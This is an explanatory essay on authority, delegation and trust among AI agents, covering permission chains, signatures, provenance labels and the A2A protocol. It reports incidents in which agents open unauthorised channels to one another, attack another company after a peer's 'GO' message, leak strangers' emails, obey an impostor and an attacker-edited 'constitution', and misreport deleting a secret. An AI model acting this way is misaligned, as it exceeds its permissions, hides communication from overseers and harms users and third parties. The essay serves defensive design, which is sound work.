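So a peer's message can change what an agent believes, and therefore how it does its task, but not what it is authorised to do. A coding agent that fixes a bug the reviewer found is doing its own task with better information, even if the reviewer phrased the report as an order. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey of ways to secure groups of agents, likewise treats trust in an agent's authorisation and trust in its information as separate measures. It recommends reporting a profile instead of a single trust score. With a single score, a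 long run of accurate bug reports would count towards permission to delete files.

A subagent needs no authority to object to an order it thinks is mistaken, because an objection only provides information. But it may not speak up. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in rank can stop junior crew from voicing concerns, and expect that models trained to follow instructions may be similarly reluctant. They also describe a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that an agent carries out without thinking about them. In a long chain of agents, a wide zone lets a small misunderstanding at the top reach the bottom unchallenged. They want agents to stop and ask when a request is permitted but doesn't fit the context.

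### The order of authority

Authority in the shop starts with the developer, who is the principal. The orchestrator has whatever part of it the developer hands over, and each subagent has whatever part the orchestrator hands on. The permissions might look like this:

| | Edit tax code | Run tests | Merge patches | Delete customer records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | yes | yes | yes | yes |
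| Orchestrator | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Coding agent | yes | yes | no | no |
| Reviewing agent | no | yes | no | no |

Suppose the coding agent starts a helper and tells it that it may edit the tax code and merge patches. The helper may edit but not merge, because the coding agent had no permission to merge. In general, if *G*₀ is the set of things the principal may do and *G*ᵢ is the set that the *i*-th grant in the chain lists, the last agent may do only what appears in every set:

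*G*₀ ∩ *G*₁ ∩ … ∩ *G*ₙ.

An agent has no authority of its own to give away. It may edit the tax code only because the developer agreed to that, and the developer never agreed to let it merge. Without this rule, limits on agents would also be useless, since an agent that may not merge could start a helper and give it permission to merge. Tomašev and colleagues go further and say that an agent should pass on only the permissions the sub-task needs, which they call privilege attenuation. This keeps the damage small if an attacker takes over an agent at the end of the chain.

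The rule doesn't stop an agent from asking someone with more permission to act for it. The coding agent can't merge, but it can ask the orchestrator to. Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its valid permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. To avoid becoming one, the orchestrator has to check whether the task the developer gave it calls for the merge. It can treat the coding agent's request as evidence that the patch is ready, but not as authorization to merge it.

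Each agent in the chain passes on less permission than it has, but it remains responsible for the work it delegates. If the helper writes a bad formula, the orchestrator holds the coding agent responsible, because the orchestrator never dealt with the helper. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that each agent check the work of the agent it delegated to and pass the signed results up the chain. The orchestrator then checks the coding agent's own work and whether the coding agent properly checked the helper's. The researchers also note that an agent can be good at a task but bad at judging who else could do it. Such an agent may need separate permission to delegate, or a third party to approve its choice.

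Even under a perfect order of authority, a principal with bad intentions can split a harmful project into pieces that each look harmless, and every agent in the chain will be acting within its permissions.

### The peer that wrote "GO"

In July 2026, OpenAI agents jointly attacked another company during internal evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were meant to work alone but found a way to leave one another messages, and then took on goals from one another. Some stopped reasoning about their own task and worked on whatever seemed useful to the group.

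One agent had a plan that would affect another company's systems. It reasoned that the user's request didn't cover this and that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm, and it paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent went ahead, noting in its reasoning that "GO authorization" had arrived. Other agents read the same messages and refused to join in, and one of them described what the group was doing as "clearly unethical".

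The message "GO" contained no new fact about the task or what the user wanted, so it gave the agent no reason to change its mind. It could matter only as an order, and it came from a peer with no more authority than the agent itself. The agent got the hard part right when it noticed that it lacked permission, but it was mistaken about who could grant it.

OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from multi-agent training. That explains why isolated agents tried to contact others. It explains less well why one of them treated a peer's message as permission, since the agents that refused were in the same situation. OpenAI's remedy addresses this second failure more directly. It is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task and permissions, even when peers are persuasive. OpenAI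 gives no figures for how well this works. The training would need to teach agents not to obey their peers' unauthorised instructions without teaching them to distrust everything their peers write, because they would then also ignore true warnings.

### Agents that mistook who was in charge

*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, shows the same confusion when humans give the orders. The six agents in the study had their own email accounts, a shared chat server and control of a computer. Each agent had an owner, and 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

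The agents did most of what strangers asked, as long as it didn't look openly harmful. One researcher complained about a lost message, said that time was short and asked an agent for a list of recent emails. The agent sent 124 records, mostly about other people's correspondence, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number when a stranger asked for it directly, but sent the whole email containing it. It reacted to how the request sounded and didn't check whether the stranger had any right to the mailbox.

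One agent mistook a researcher for its owner after the researcher changed their display name to match the owner's. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account number was wrong and refused. But in a new private channel, where it had no memory of the earlier conversation, it accepted the name. It then deleted its stored memory and instructions on request and gave the impostor administrative control.

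An agent can also take instructions from a document that someone else can edit. One researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher later edited the text to add special days when the agent was to behave in certain ways, such as trying to get other agents to shut down. The agent refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the instructions until it had complied with all of them. It also sent the link to another agent unprompted, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too.

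Some attacks failed. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of a message with fake system commands or tags claiming special authority. In another test, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly disbelieved the email, but they checked it by messaging the chat account to ask whether the owner still controlled it, and an impostor would also have said yes. The agents then treated each other's agreement as confirmation, but it added no evidence because both had relied on the same account.

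One exchange between agents went better. A researcher had asked two agents to move a file, and only one had refused. When it read that the other had complied, it warned that the researcher was following the same pattern with both of them. The second agent asked their owner for guidance and said it would stop complying. Unlike "GO", the warning included a reason that the recipient could check against its own experience. But Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in the second agent's memory files, so the policy may not have lasted.

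They conclude that the agents had no working model of whom they served and what they owed to everyone else. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. The study wasn't designed to measure how often this happens, and its set-up went against the software's advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly. But it does show that naming an agent's owner in a file the agent sees on every turn doesn't reliably make it act for that owner.

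### Proving who sent a message

A digital signature would have exposed the impostor who used someone else's name. The sender computes the signature from the message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the check succeeds, the message came from someone who holds the secret key, and nobody has altered it since.

A valid signature doesn't make a message true. If the reviewing agent never ran the tests, its signed report that all 140 passed is still false. A signature also doesn't show that the sender is allowed to give an order, so the recipient needs a list of what each key holder may ask for. An attacker who steals a key, or tricks the agent that holds it, can also produce valid signatures.

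An agent and its owner need to agree in advance on how the owner will prove their identity if they lose an account. The two agents in the email test rejected every other proof of identity that the researcher offered. One reasonably pointed out that accepting methods the researcher had chosen would let the researcher define what counts as proof. But an owner who really had lost the account would have had no way to prove who they were. A prearranged second channel solves this as long as the same attacker is unlikely to control both channels.

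### Limiting permission to the task

Permission limits protect the system even when an agent believes the wrong person, if something other than the model enforces them. A coding agent whose credentials don't work on the customer database can't delete customer records, even if a message persuades it to try. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites work by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues on the weakness of leaving a language model in sole charge of security procedures, and concludes that these procedures should operate independently of the model.

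An agent's permissions can be narrower than access to a whole tool. Tomašev and colleagues suggest, for example, letting an agent read certain rows of a table but not change them. For sensitive systems, they would grant access only when a task needs it and end it when the task is done. They would also cancel permissions throughout a chain of agents if one agent's reputation suddenly dropped or a monitor detected odd behaviour.

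Tight permissions reduce how much an orchestrator needs to check. The shop's threshold of 93.75% for merging a patch unread assumes that the check is perfect and that a bad patch costs 10 dollars. If the coding agent can change only one small part of the code, so that the worst loss is 4 dollars, the threshold falls to 1 − 0.5/(4 − 2), or 75%.

Limits can't make an agent act well within them. The coding agent needs permission to edit the code that calculates tax, and it can still write the wrong formula there. Limits that are too tight also block legitimate work, and people who tire of granting exceptions may end up approving every request.

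### Marking where content came from

An agent reads orders from its principal alongside web pages, files and other agents' messages. Software can label each item with its source, which makes it possible to apply a rule such as "web pages can't give orders". *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* counts a verifiable origin, protection from tampering and being recent enough among the things that make information trustworthy.

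A label shows where content came from but not whether it is right, and a poorly chosen one can mislead. The agent read the constitution from its own memory, normally a trusted source. A useful label would have recorded that an outsider could still edit the text. The software could also have stored a fixed copy, so that later changes had no effect until the owner approved them.

Labels are easy to lose when agents summarise. If the orchestrator writes a plan based partly on the test log and partly on an unchecked message from the coding agent, the next agent sees only the plan. The safe rule is to give the plan the label of its least trusted source. Applied strictly, this rule soon marks nearly everything as untrusted, so designers have to decide which checks allow a label to be raised.

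### Keeping data apart from instructions

Labels help only if the agent respects them, and a language model receives labels, instructions and data in the same stream of text. Shapira and colleagues argue that the model therefore cannot reliably tell an instruction from data that looks like one. They regard prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, as a structural feature of such systems rather than a fixable bug.

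A model that usually refuses injected orders is safer than one that doesn't, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The researcher who rewrote the constitution had better odds, because the agent's refusals helped show what to change.

A designer can get a firmer guarantee by keeping the untrusted text away from any model that can act on it. Suppose a small program, or a model with no permissions, reads the reviewing agent's report and passes on only three numbers: how many tests ran, how many passed and how many failed. An order to delete the old tax routine would never reach the orchestrator, because only the numbers are passed on. The numbers can still be false. The orchestrator also loses any useful remark that isn't one of those numbers, such as a warning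 that the tests don't cover refunds, so this separation suits routine reports better than open-ended advice.

### Asking a human before acts that can't be undone

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish actions whose effects an agent can't reverse, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an external email, from reversible ones, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry. If a human must approve actions of the first kind, an agent's misjudgement isn't enough by itself to cause irreversible harm.

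The requirement is practical only if it applies to selected actions. If an orchestrator takes 200 actions in a day and asks for approval of each, a developer who takes a minute to answer each request will spend more than three hours on them. If ten of the actions are irreversible, asking only about those takes ten minutes, and the developer is more likely to read each request properly. Tomašev and colleagues warn against assuming that a person can oversee any number of agents without tiring and missing errors.

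Approval has to come from someone with the authority to give it. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* asked for confirmation before resetting its email set-up, but it asked the stranger who wanted the reset. The stranger approved, and the owner lost a working email system. The agent then reported that it had deleted the stranger's secret, which was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. An agent's description of a proposed action can be wrong in the same way, and a person relying on it can approve one thing and get another. The request for approval should therefore show the exact command and what it will affect, taken from the system itself where possible.

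### What agent protocols provide

Agents from different companies need common rules for finding and addressing one another. The best-known set is Agent2Agent (A2A), which reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and is developed under the Linux Foundation. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires each agent that offers services to publish an agent card, a file that describes its skills and how to contact it. The agent must also authenticate every request it receives, using established web security methods. Each operator's own policies then determine what an authenticated client may ask for.

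Signing an agent card is optional. Ghumare (2026) warns in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that an attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, or hide instructions to the client's model in the card's descriptions. A signature lets the client detect tampering, but the client must still decide whether to deal with the organisation that signed the card. Even on a signed card, the skills listed are the agent's own description of itself.

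The protocol's most useful feature for authority is that an agent can request more of it partway through a task. Suppose the coding agent discovers that its fix requires a change to customer records. It pauses the task, marks it as needing authorisation and explains why. The orchestrator can't grant this, so it pauses its own task and passes the request to the developer. If the developer agrees, the credential for the change should go straight to the coding agent over a secure channel, because any agent that relayed it could read it. The coding agent then holds a permission that the orchestrator lacks, which is legitimate because it came from the developer.

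Ghumare stresses that the pause itself doesn't authorise anything, and that an agent mustn't assume that a credential it got during one pause covers later messages. Under these rules, a peer's "GO" would be just another message. But a protocol governs only the messages agents send through it, and the agents in OpenAI's evaluations had made their own channel.

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares A2A with other protocols by the grounds each gives one agent for trusting another, and distinguishes six kinds. The last column of the table adds what an orchestrator would still have to find out.

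| Ground for trust | What it consists of | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential that the agent or a third party issued | Whether the issuer is careful and independent |
| Claim | The agent's own description, such as an agent card | Whether the description is true |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence, such as a signature or proof that a certain program ran | Whether it was the right program for the job |
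| Stake | Money that the agent forfeits if it misbehaves | Whether cheating would earn more than the agent stands to lose |
| Reputation | Feedback from others | Whether the feedback is honest and still applies |
| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do | Whether it acts well within the limits |

A stake has to be large when misconduct is hard to detect. If a false report earns an agent 100 dollars and has a 25% chance of exposure, the agent must stand to lose at least 400 dollars for lying to be unprofitable on average. Tomašev and colleagues describe a version in which the agent posts a deposit before it starts work. A client who disputes the result has to post a matching deposit, which discourages false complaints. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of humans or agents does.

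Only the last of the six grounds bears directly on what an agent may do. The others help the orchestrator choose which agents to hire and believe. The protocols divide in a similar way. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes the Model Context Protocol as covering which tools an agent can use, and A2A as covering which agent handles a task. Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, a draft standard, notes that neither inherently covers how to find agents and decide whether to trust them, so it adds three public registries, for identities, client feedback and the results of independent checks. The shop could learn from these registries that a coding agent has satisfied 500 clients, but not whether the agent may access the shop's customer records.

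Long chains of agents are the hardest case for the current standards. *A2A Trust* (2026), a proposal for an internet standard, finds that no current standard fully records where an agent came from when one agent starts another that then calls a service. In a Microsoft system, a trusted server checks each step when an agent acts on a user's behalf, so agents don't have to vouch for themselves. According to the proposal, this approach fails between agents because they come and go quickly, start one another as needed, and have no common register of the templates they are built from. In the shop, one company runs every agent, so its own server can issue all the permissions and record which agent started which. When two companies' agents hire each other, there may be no such server. Without one, the second company can confirm that a request came from the first company's agent, but not that any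 person there asked for it.
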